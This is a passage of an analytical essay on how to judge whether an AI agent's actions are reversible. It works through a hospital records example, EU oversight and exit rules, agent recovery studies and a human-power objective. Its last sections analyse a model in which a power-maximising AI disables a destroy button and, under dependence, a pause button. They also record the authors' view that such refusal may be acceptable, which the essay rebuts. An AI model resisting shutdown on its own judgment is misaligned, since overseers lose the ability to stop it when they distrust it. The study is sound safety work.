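The EU's AI Act partly writes this view into law. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for listed uses, such as the administration of justice. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

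*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. It cites draft guidelines in which the European Commission takes a similar approach to classifying systems as high-risk. Under these guidelines, putting a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output.

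On its face, "output" does not cover consequences. The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), lists outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The change a decision causes in the environment therefore seems to be separate from the output.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the clause into questions for companies, such as whether overseers can adjust a ranking of applicants, whether the design allows timely reversal after an alert, and how the company logs reversals. An overseer could move an applicant back up the ranking in a minute, but that does her little good if the system has already sent her a rejection and she has accepted another job.

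There is a reasonable case for reading Article 14 more broadly. When an agent alters a record, the decision and the alteration may be a single event, so the alteration is the only thing to reverse. The article's stated aim is also to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and overseers could hardly do that by correcting outputs while leaving the harm in place. Gardhouse and colleagues take the article to assume that reversing agents' actions is feasible. Nannini and colleagues want real-time intervention where an agent's actions are irreversible, and a way to undo actions where that is feasible.

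Even on the broader reading, the text doesn't require that people be able to manage without the AI. Providers may build oversight measures into the system itself, so an undo command that the AI carries out would apparently qualify. The Act also requires the overseers' powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". The best argument for a stricter duty rests on the requirement that oversight be effective. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses that requirement to argue that providers may have to design for oversight before an agent acts, if reacting afterwards is not effective enough. One could similarly argue that an undo command is not effective if it stops working when someone switches the AI off. These rules may not help the hospital, though, because an AI that manages drug stocks and appointments might not count as high-risk under the Act.

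### Tools, agents and suppliers

People already rely on machines to undo things. Hospitals, for example, need computers to restore a database. If an action counted as reversible only when people could undo it by hand, almost nothing done in a modern office would be reversible.

Supporters can reply that a tool doesn't choose whether to help. A backup program either works or fails when someone gives it the right command, and people can test it to find out which. A capable agent might refuse to restore old records because they would interfere with its own goals. This is a real difference, but the company that supplies a tool can also choose whether to help, and a government can dictate that choice.

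Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A hospital that depended on Fable 5 to restore its records would have had to wait nearly three weeks because of a dispute unrelated to hospitals. A backup service run from a supplier's own computers could become unavailable in the same way.

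To meet this objection, the rule must change to let people use machines, but only machines that they control and that would keep working if the acting AI were off and its provider had withdrawn. A conversion program on the hospital's own server would qualify, but the same program would not if the AI's provider ran it as an online service.

### Valuable actions and the cost of the rule

One objection to this view is that people could never undo some of the most useful things an AI might do. For example, it might repair a flaw in the software of a million computers overnight in a way that no team of engineers could reverse. The objection would defeat a ban on all such actions, but the rule only sends them to a person for review. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it deserves beforehand.

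As AIs improve, however, people will probably be able to undo less and less of what the AIs do, so more actions will go to reviewers, who may start approving them unread. Existing rules already require a lot of review. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rule to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, it required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Their rule is based on what the agent's side can restore, so a rule based on what people can undo could require more or fewer approvals. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the burden of oversight reduces the value of using agents.

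Collingridge accepted that making errors easy to correct usually takes a lot of resources. Croy thinks this undermines Collingridge's advice. Resources are limited, so a developer has to decide how much to devote to correctability. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said nobody can predict while a technology is new, and the mistakes might be trivial. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be at least as reasonable.

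This is a good objection to buying correctability at any price, but the hospital can make do with a rough prediction. Suppose each day without usable records costs £5,000, so that 280 days would cost £1.4 million and the rehearsed four days £20,000. If keeping the rehearsed procedure ready costs £40,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of needing it exceeds

$$\frac{40{,}000}{1{,}400{,}000-20{,}000}\approx 2.9\%$$

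The managers only need to know whether the chance is above or below about 3%, but with an unfamiliar AI they may have to guess even that. Croy suggests that developers of a new technology should keep some correctable options among those they pursue. The hospital could do this by leaving a few wards on the old system for the first year.

The view therefore needs a second change to meet the cost objection. It makes sense to insist that people be able to undo an action without the AI where a slow recovery would do serious harm, as with the drug stock, and to relax that requirement for the canteen menu.

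### Which people

"People" could mean the pharmacist on duty tonight, who can't restore anything, or the hospital's staff, who need 280 days. It could also mean every database specialist in the country, and if the hospital could hire a few hundred of them, they might finish in two weeks. With no limit on people, time or money, human reversibility would become almost as permissive as the actor-relative view.

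Article 14 offers a partial answer, because it gives the power to reverse an output to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains, Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. These rules settle who decides on a reversal, but those people may need others to carry it out. The people who want the reversal may be different again. Shi and DiFranzo insist that a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected, and a patient whose appointment has vanished has a similar claim.

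The rule therefore has to specify which people must be able to undo the action and how long they have. A sensible choice is the people the overseer could call on before the harm became serious, and that group may shrink as staff leave or fall out of practice. With these additions, human reversibility needs much the same information as an indexed judgment, but it still gives a single yes or no and never counts the acting AI's own ability towards a yes.

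## The view that a reversibility judgment must name the reversing party and its means

Once a manager has recorded which people could undo a change, with which machines and by when, also marking the change "reversible" adds very little. Supporters of indexed reversibility would therefore drop the label and record each party's access, tools, time and cost, and how fully that party could restore the earlier state.

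Suppose again that each day without usable records costs the hospital £5,000. The acting AI, using its own log and present access, could restore the old records in 1 day, at a loss of £5,000. An independent AI could do it in 10 days, at a loss of £50,000, if the hospital gave it the archive and permission to write to the live system. The staff alone would need 280 days, at a loss of £1.4 million. A manager who reads this learns that the change isn't permanent and that the hospital would be in serious trouble without an AI.

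### Reachability for a named party

The reachability formula of Krakovna and colleagues takes a maximum over what the acting AI could do. To apply it to another party, one restricts the maximum to what that party could do:

$$R_P(x;y)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_P}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\Pi_P$ is the set of policies that party $P$ could carry out with the access, tools and information it would have at the time. For the hospital's records, with a discount of 0.99 a day, the scores from the earlier table are 0.99 for the acting AI, 0.90 for the independent AI and 0.06 for the staff alone. If the hospital calls any change with a score of at least 0.5 reversible, the restructuring is reversible for either AI but irreversible for the staff alone, although the change and the archive are the same in each case.

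When the time needed to reverse an action is certain, setting a threshold is equivalent to setting a deadline. A threshold of 0.5 allows about 68 days. A threshold of 0.95 allows only five days, so the independent AI fails as well. At 0.05, the limit is nearly 300 days and every party passes.

A party's means can matter as much as who the party is. If the hospital had a tested program for converting the records back, the same staff would need four days instead of 280, and their score would rise from 0.06 to 0.96. The formula can also account for money if $\Pi_P$ excludes any policy the party couldn't afford. With a budget of £100,000, the staff couldn't afford the 280-day plan, so without the program their score would be 0.

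The score is less useful when the outcome is uncertain. A party that has a 90% chance of restoring the records in a day, and otherwise never restores them, scores 0.89. The independent AI, which is certain to restore them in 10 days, scores almost the same, 0.90. But a hospital that can survive a slow recovery and not a failed one should much prefer the independent AI. The record should therefore give the time and the chance of success separately.

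### The five recovery classes

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is the closest published one to this view. Each of its classes applies to a declared "principal" and assumes that party's authority and available means of recovery.

| Class | What recovery requires | What the agent may do by default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The principal has a record of the earlier state and can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
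| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to a state the principal accepts, at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act autonomously |

An action's most serious effect determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless trusted hints about it justify a lower class.

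When the principal is the agent, a recovery that needs a human falls in R3, because exact restoration must not depend on another person's intervention. R3 is riskier than the class for recoveries the agent can perform itself. Suppose an agent can file a request for leave but can't withdraw it, while any manager could cancel it with one click. The request apparently belongs in R3, so the agent must ask first. The hospital's restructuring could qualify as R1 when the AI makes it, so the AI could act first and tell the staff afterwards, even though they would need 280 days to reverse the change without the AI.

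This ordering makes sense for automating tasks. People use agents to save time, and a mistake the agent can fix takes up little of it. A mistake that needs a manager interrupts her, and she may not be available. But an overseer has to plan for the possibility that the agent itself is at fault. In that case the manager's click would still work but the agent's own recovery might not, so for oversight R1 and R3 are often in the wrong order.

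An operator could fix this by classifying each action twice, once for the agent and once for the people left if it were off, and requiring approval when either result is bad. The definition of R3 would also have to change, because every recovery in the second classification requires a human, so the one-click cancellation and the 280-day rebuild would both be R3. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge a related weakness in R3, that it combines recovery that needs a human with all changes to access and availability.

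Their register covers 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Its draft labels put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample, his ratings matched the draft in 50.7% of cases, and were more severe in 67 cases and less severe in six. He moved 15 of the R1 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. The differences concerned who can perform the recovery, whether outsiders might see the change, and whether a possible failure should count. The two researchers don't break the differences down by cause, so it's unclear how many would have been removed by specifying the principal more carefully.

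AI helped draft the register and propose most of Sufi's ratings, so the 50.7% doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement. It doesn't estimate the match across the whole register either, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, and they ran no live trial that measured harm. The study gives good reason to state recovery assumptions openly but much weaker reason to adopt these particular classes.

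### An independent AI as the reversing party

The hospital's 10-day option is attractive because it doesn't rely on the AI that made the change and spares the staff most of a year's work. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, call reliance on human operators for repairs "neither scalable nor practical", especially as agents become more autonomous. That raises the question of how well one AI can repair what another has done.

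Dokme, Avsian and Heck tested this fairly directly in *SecondChance* (2026). They collected errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models resume from the exact state after each of 129 errors. In most runs, a different model had made the error. The models corrected 2% of the errors without help, and the rate was the same when they were told that an error had occurred or which action it was. A repair plan, which described the error and gave a checked way to undo it where one was known, raised the rate to 11%. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% without help and 43% with a plan. It both corrected the error and finished the task in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan.

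Many of the errors had no known fix, which lowers all these rates. But on 37 errors that the researchers had already fixed, the best model with a plan completed only 54% of the recoveries, and six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10%. All 12 had the same tools, starting state and kind of plan. This is good evidence for naming the party as well as its access. It is weaker evidence about the hospital, because the fixable errors typically involved a single field, ten of the models were open-weight, and a system built for restoring databases might do much better.

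The repair plans also suggest that an independent AI would need an account of what changed and how to change it back, since an alarm alone would be of little use to it. A log of every write, kept by the database itself, is safer than an account from the acting AI, because a faulty AI may write a faulty account. The acting AI must not be able to edit that log. The independent AI also needs credentials that the acting AI can't revoke, and someone has to set these up before the emergency.

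Even with good records and access, a second AI is a poor backup if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose each of two AIs would fail at one restoration in ten. Both would fail at one in a hundred if their failures were independent, but at one in twenty if the second failed in half the cases where the first did.

Buying from a different developer doesn't guarantee independent failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the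 researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A hospital that bought one such model to back up the other could find that both made the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and overlapping training data is one possible explanation. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide to models' independence than who developed them. They measured how differently 38 models organised their free-text answers, and how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other sets of questions. Agreement on wrong answers, beyond what chance would produce, was about half as high for the most different pairs as for the most similar.

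None of these studies tested restoration, and two models that choose the same wrong answer in a quiz might still fail at different repairs. But the results undermine the assumption that a different company's AI will fail in different cases. To find out, the hospital would have to give both AIs the same trial restorations and compare their failures.

Designers also use "independent" in weaker senses. *Task-State Governance* describes an independent verifier that checks an agent's work from fresh screenshots and shares none of the agent's conversation history. In the experiments, the agent and verifier ran on the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, and the designers acknowledge that separating them this way doesn't eliminate correlated failures. Of the 63 documents on agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only four made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent.

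A simpler problem is that two AIs with a shared supplier can become unavailable together. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026, a hospital that relied on one to undo the other's work would have lost both. The same could happen with AIs from different developers if both run on one cloud company's computers.

### Rehearsals, outside records and expiry dates

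Any entry in the hospital's record could be wrong, including the one about the acting AI. An AI may restructure records flawlessly but be bad at restoring them. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that current agents that operate a computer through its screen lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from ordinary competence, because a single success rate mixes the two.

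The hospital could test each entry with a timed rehearsal on a copy of the system, as in the staff's four-day test. The acting AI must be off throughout unless it is the party being tested. If the staff ask it even one question, the rehearsal shows only that they can restore the records with its help.

*Lost in Recovery* offers a useful standard of success: a recovered state matches its target if the same later actions have the same results in both. The staff could book a patient and order a drug in both the restored copy and a copy of the old system, then compare the results. *UndoBench* also tests faults that occur before, during and after a change to a remote system. A hospital rehearsal should likewise include a restructuring that stopped halfway, because the staff may switch the AI off in the middle of one.

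Restoration can cause new damage. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent returned to an earlier checkpoint may send slightly different requests the second time, and so repeat a payment or restore a permission that someone had revoked. The rehearsal copy should therefore capture outgoing payments and messages without sending them. The correction also may not last. In one of Dokme and colleagues' three test environments, models corrected the error at some point in 84 runs with a repair plan, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. Even when the researchers' own software made the correction, models undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. If the hospital switches the acting AI back on after a restoration, it should monitor the records for a while.

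The archive and the instructions for using it must be kept where the acting AI can't alter or delete them, since a fault that damages the live records might otherwise damage the backup too.

A successful rehearsal goes out of date as bookings accumulate in the new form, trained staff leave and developers replace their models. Each claim should therefore have an expiry date. An entry might state that the staff can restore the records in four days, that they last did so on 3 March, and that the claim lapses on 3 June or when anyone changes the record format. (A new test may also bring good news, if the independent AI has improved.)

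Dokme and colleagues followed 30 of their test runs step by step to see when errors became impossible to fix. In the nine runs where they could identify the exact point, it was the erroneous action itself. An expiry date would not help with such errors, because they are permanent immediately. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end. But these were short simulated runs, whereas in a hospital other people keep working on the records that someone may later have to restore.

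### Exit strategies in EU financial law

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already imposes a rule with many of these features on banks and other financial firms that use outside suppliers of computing services. Where a service supports a "critical or important" function, Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit strategy. The firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business or harming the service to its clients. It must plan how to move the service and the data to another supplier or back in-house, and its exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically.

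Other provisions resemble the conditions for an independent AI. Before signing, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would rely on one supplier, or on "closely connected" ones, for several important services. The contract must provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract ends. The firm must also be able to end the contract if the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively. This last requirement is close to the argument from oversight for human reversibility.

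DORA also requires a transition period in which the outgoing supplier continues the service. This helps when the exit is orderly, but it is like relying on the acting AI to help replace itself. The Act therefore also requires contingency measures for cases such as the supplier's failure. It sets no general number of days for an exit, and the amount of testing needed depends partly on the firm's size and risks.

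The Act wouldn't bind the hospital, and it requires firms to be able to leave a supplier, which is different from restoring an earlier state. A bank can comply by moving to a new supplier without going back to its old system. The hospital might also prefer to switch. If an independent AI could take over the new records as they stand, the hospital could replace the acting AI without restoring anything. A good record would list that option beside the restoration times.

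### Which party should count

Critics can object that naming the reversing party and its means only postpones the question of whose ability counts. Someone must still answer it when they use the record to decide whether the agent should proceed or wait. A supplier that wanted fewer interruptions could advertise the acting AI's 1 day and put the 280 days in an appendix.

Supporters can reply that the relevant party depends on the decision. If the staff merely dislike the new layout, the acting AI's 1 day is the right figure. If the manager is deciding whether the AI may act without review, she needs the figure for a party that would still be available if the AI turned out to be faulty. For a decision about changing supplier, the independent AI's 10 days is a better guide. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that users, operators, auditors and affected third parties may each need different evidence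 about the same action.

People may also disagree about what a good restoration is. Li and colleagues had two people independently rate each of 130 pairs of recovery plans, and agreement between the raters was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that good recovery depends partly on whose interests come first. Their scenarios were hypothetical, but a pharmacist who wants the stock figures back tonight and an auditor who wants every entry accounted for could easily disagree in the same way. The record should therefore also state whose standard the restoration must meet.

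The reply is sound, but the hospital must still decide in advance which party counts for each kind of approval. That choice can't be settled by a formula, and suppliers will have an interest in it. Indexing at least makes the choice visible. A manager and a supplier who disagree about the tick may well agree about the 1, 10 and 280 days, and can then argue about which of them matters. The drawback is a longer form, which busy managers may stop reading if they get one for every action. The hospital should therefore reserve the full record for changes such as the restructuring and use a tick for actions such as a password reset, which anyone on the help desk could redo.

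## The view that human power, not reversibility, is what should be measured

Some researchers propose measuring human power, or what people can still achieve, instead of reversibility. The actor-relative, human and indexed views all concern who could get the hospital's old records back, but the hospital may not need them. If a fire destroyed the archive and the staff could run every ward on the new records by themselves, the change would be permanent and few people would mind. The staff would be in a bad position if the archive survived but nobody could order a drug without the AI, even if the AI could restore everything in a day.

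On this view, the manager's form would have questions about what staff and patients could do before and after the change, instead of a box marked "reversible". Getting the old records back would be included, but only as one of many things they might want to do.

### Adding other agents' prospects to the reward

An early version of the proposal comes from reinforcement learning. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, pointed out that some work on side effects, including Krakovna's and Turner's, considered only the acting agent's own future abilities. In their basic setup, the AI finishes its task alone, and other agents then act in the world it leaves behind. If it finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward:

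$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a guess at how much reward others can expect from $s'$ onwards, $P(V)$ is the probability attached to that guess, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much the AI cares about the others, and at zero it ignores them. One variant uses the worst case instead of the average. Another penalises the AI for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but does not reward it for leaving them better off.

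Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI walking to an exit past Alice's garden in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, the AI goes around her flowers. With a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence to protect them, losing 50 points, and a third agent, Bob, then has to take the long way too. They also describe a variant that rewards the AI for leaving things so that others can still start the tasks they know how to do, which is closer to measuring ability.

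The others act only after the AI has finished, so their prospects depend on what they can do without its further help. In the hospital, the score would drop if the AI left behind records that the staff couldn't use alone, even if the AI could have quickly changed them back. But the designers must guess what others value, and the score doesn't include anyone they leave out.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure

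Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise object that reachability and attainable utility measure what an agent's actions rule out "from the agent's perspective". Their own measure estimates how well people could attain each of a wide range of goals they might have, so it doesn't require anyone to know what people want. An earlier version of the measure appears in their *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), but the formulas below follow the 2026 version.

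A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which ward 6 has its insulin. A person's capability to attain it from state $s$ is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. With the same discount as before, the staff's capability to get the old records back equals the earlier reachability scores, 0.99 if the AI restores them on request and 0.06 if it doesn't.

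Reachability assumes the agent's best possible policy, while the capability formula averages over what the AI will actually do under its policy and how people would actually pursue the goal, including their mistakes. The AI's ability to restore the records therefore counts in full toward the staff's capability if it would help them, and not at all if it would refuse.

A person's power, in bits, combines her capabilities over all the goals:

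$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If she can be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits, so two goals give 1 bit and sixteen give 4. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a choice between two certain outcomes still gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses gives $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits, because she can attain each of the four possible outcomes with a probability of only one half.

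Empowerment, an older measure, is the amount of information a person's actions can transmit to future states of the world. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) warn that an assistant maximising empowerment may choose an interface that gives a person broad influence over things irrelevant to her goals instead of one that lets her attain every goal she might hold. For example, a hospital screen with a thousand colour schemes could score higher than one that can order any drug in stock.

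Heitzig and Potham then combine the power of all the people concerned, over time and over chance:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}\qquad L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\geq t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

$P$ is everyone's power at one moment and $L$ is their power over the long term, with $\gamma_r$ discounting later moments. The parameters $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ set how strongly the score penalises inequality between people, between moments and between lucky and unlucky outcomes. The penalties are so severe that, with $\xi$ at 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to one other person who already had such a choice.

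The AI chooses actions with a high $L$ more often than others, but it doesn't always choose the highest, in case the measure is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also suggest using $L$ as a limit on an AI that pursues some other objective, so that it could take an action only if it expected human power not to fall in the long run. This limit would be the closest equivalent to an approval rule based on reversibility.

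Such an AI would be careful with irreversible actions even without a special rule about them. In one of their examples, a person wants the AI to do one of two things, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and can't undo the choice. By their formula, her capability is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, because the extra delay lowers her capability more than avoiding further mistakes raises it. The AI would therefore most likely ask once.

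### Dependence and the pause button

Counting the AI's help as part of people's power has a less welcome consequence, which Heitzig and Potham derive in Proposition 10 of the 2026 paper. In their model, one person has power $y$ while the AI is active and a smaller power $x$ while it isn't. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. The AI assumes the person will pause it with probability $p$ and destroy it with probability $q$ whenever the buttons are enabled. Each enabled button also adds a little to her power, because it gives her one more thing she can bring about.

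For most values of these parameters, the AI disables the destroy button, since pressing it would permanently reduce the human's power to $x$. It leaves the pause button enabled unless $p$, $q$ or the gap $y-x$ is too large.

The condition for keeping the pause button is simple when $\xi$ and $\eta$ are 1 and the destroy button is off. If $x$ and $y$ are numbers of attainable goals, the score at each moment penalises 1 divided by that number. The AI therefore keeps the pause button when

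$$\frac{1-\gamma_r p}{y+1}+\frac{\gamma_r p}{x+1}<\frac{1}{y}$$

The left side is the average penalty with the button, and the right side is the penalty without it. For $y=100$, $x=90$ and $\gamma_r=0.99$, Heitzig and Potham find that the AI keeps the button if $p$ is below about 1 in 11. By the same formula, if the person could attain 99 goals without the AI, the AI would keep the button however often she used it. If she could attain only 50, the AI would keep the button only if it expected to be paused no more than about 1% of the time.

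The figure of 1 in 11 depends on the units of $x$ and $y$. The 2025 paper counts them in goals. The 2026 paper describes them in bits, but its formulas still treat them as numbers of goals. If the gap of 10 were in bits, the AI's help would multiply the number of goals within the person's reach by about a thousand, and the AI would disable the button unless $p$ were below about 1 in 1,000.

This formally links dependence to resistance to shutdown. The less people can do without the AI, the more a pause lowers the AI's estimate of their power, and the stronger its reason to prevent one. The AI would have this reason even if a pause frustrated no goal of its own. If the hospital's staff forgot how to work without such an AI, $x$ would fall, and an AI that had accepted a pause button in its first year might disable it in its fifth.

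Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might refuse a pause, but they doubt that this is undesirable, since it would refuse only when refusing increased human power. But the AI is the one estimating that increase, and a hospital, for example, has most reason to pause an AI when it no longer trusts the AI's estimates.

The model also leaves out the main reason for having a pause button, which is to prevent harm. The person presses it with the same probability whether the AI is working well or badly, and a pause never prevents harm. If people mostly paused faulty AIs, the button would have more value in the model, and the result might well be different. The proposition also describes an AI that knows $x$, $y$, $p$ and $q$ and maximises this particular score, which no current commercial AI is known to do.

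### A choice between more help and a better fallback

The measure weighs the AI's help against people's own abilities. Suppose the hospital can reorganise its records in two ways. Option A lets people do more while the AI works, and option B leaves them better off if the AI fails.

| | Goals attainable with the AI | Goals attainable without it | Power with the AI | Power without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
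| Option A | 16 | 1 | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Option B | 8 | 2 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Let $f$ be the probability that the AI fails. For one person at one later moment, with no discounting and with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1, the long-term score reduces to $L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}[2^{-I}]$. For $k$ certain goals, $2^{-I}$ is $1/k$, so

$$L_A=-\log_2\!\left(\frac{1-f}{16}+f\right)\qquad L_B=-\log_2\!\left(\frac{1-f}{8}+\frac{f}{2}\right)$$

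A smaller number inside the brackets means a higher score. Option A therefore wins when

$$\frac{1-f}{16}+f<\frac{1-f}{8}+\frac{f}{2}$$

$$\frac{f}{2}<\frac{1-f}{16}$$

$$8f<1-f$$

$$f<\frac{1}{9}$$

When the chance of failure is exactly 1/9, both options score about 2.6 bits, and above that option B scores higher. If one averaged the bits instead, option A would score higher until the chance of failure reached one half. The formula switches to option B at a much lower chance because it gives so much weight to the case in which people can do almost nothing.

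The AI's choice depends on its estimate of $f$. If it doesn't model the possibility that it might fail, that estimate is 0, and it will choose option A however helpless people would be without it.

### Assuming that the AI will fail

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to make the AI plan as if it might fail, whatever it has learned about its own reliability. In the milder version, designers add to its model of the world a chance above $1-\gamma_r$, at every step, that it will stop working temporarily or permanently. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, that chance is more than 1%, so the AI must expect its next failure within about a hundred steps on average. A plan that leaves people helpless without the AI then scores badly.

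The harsher version adds a chance that the AI becomes permanently corrupted. If that happens, the calculation reverses the sign of the power score, so the AI has to plan for a successor that works to reduce human power. An AI that stops would leave the hospital's staff with the old archive and their own skills, whereas a corrupted one might use its passwords to lock them out. An AI that planned for this should therefore have a reason to limit its own access beforehand. Heitzig and Potham also mention an intermediate version, in which the AI assumes that it may start to act at random.

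The remedy might also make pausing easier. If the AI responded by keeping the archive usable and training the staff, $x$ would rise towards $y$, and the AI would have less reason to disable the pause button. But Heitzig and Potham propose these safeguards without testing them, and the results depend a good deal on the failure rate the designers choose. In the hospital's choice, option A would still win at an assumed failure rate of 1%. If the options offered 1,024 goals with the AI and 1 without, against 512 and 2, option B would win once $f$ exceeded 1/513.

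The assumed chance of failure also affects whose ability counts. At $f=0$, the measure fully counts whatever the AI will do for people, much as the actor-relative view does, while at $f=1$ it counts only what they can do without the AI, as human reversibility does. Designers who choose a value in between decide how much weight to give each view. This is more flexible than a checkbox, but a busy manager would find it much harder to inspect.

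### Who estimates what people can do

To calculate human power, the AI needs a model of how people would pursue each goal. If it overestimates the pharmacists, it will think it has left them able to cope. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, a kind of wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) think AI systems will nevertheless have to make more and more of these judgments. They argue that an AI can change what people intend, so people's approval of its actions doesn't show that they have kept control over their future. They want AI systems to treat preserving human agency as a separate objective and to evaluate the effects on it themselves. They also discuss the worry that doing this for everyone is computationally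 intractable.

Their argument is a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but a weaker reason to leave the evaluation to the AI proposing the action. The hospital could ask an independent AI for the estimate, or compare the acting AI's estimate with a rehearsal in which the staff work without it. Either check would catch some overoptimistic estimates, although two AIs may share mistaken assumptions about pharmacists.

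The list of goals is another source of error. If it contained fifty ways to format a stock report and only one entry for giving a patient the right drug, the formula would give formatting the report fifty times the weight of giving the drug. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead of using a separate list. This makes it harder for anyone to choose a list that suits them, but the count would still depend on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

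Even if the list of goals were perfect, people would care about some goals far more than others. A change could add dozens of minor options but make it impossible to find out who had received a contaminated blood transfusion. The power score might go up, while a reversibility test would at least flag the lost transfusion records. Designers could give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, and let the AI revise the weights as it learns. But the AI would then need beliefs about what people want, and their measure was meant to avoid the need for such beliefs.

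### Whether help from an AI is human power

The most basic disagreement is over whether people have a power if they have it only with an AI's help. It would be odd to deny this altogether, since a patient with a pacemaker can do more than she could without one, and nobody would call her powerless because she couldn't repair it. Heitzig and Potham's rule is also stricter than it may look, because an AI's skill counts toward a person's power only if the AI's policy is to use that skill for whichever goal the person chooses.

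However, people can gain power by this measure while the AI gains much more. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI that opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The AI immediately hands over the switches people can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches people can't use would only delay the next box. Human power rises with every box, and the AI's power rises faster. Turner's method would penalise the AI's gains, but this measure doesn't count them unless they reduce what people can attain. It also doesn't directly count any bargaining power the AI or its provider might gain from people's dependence.

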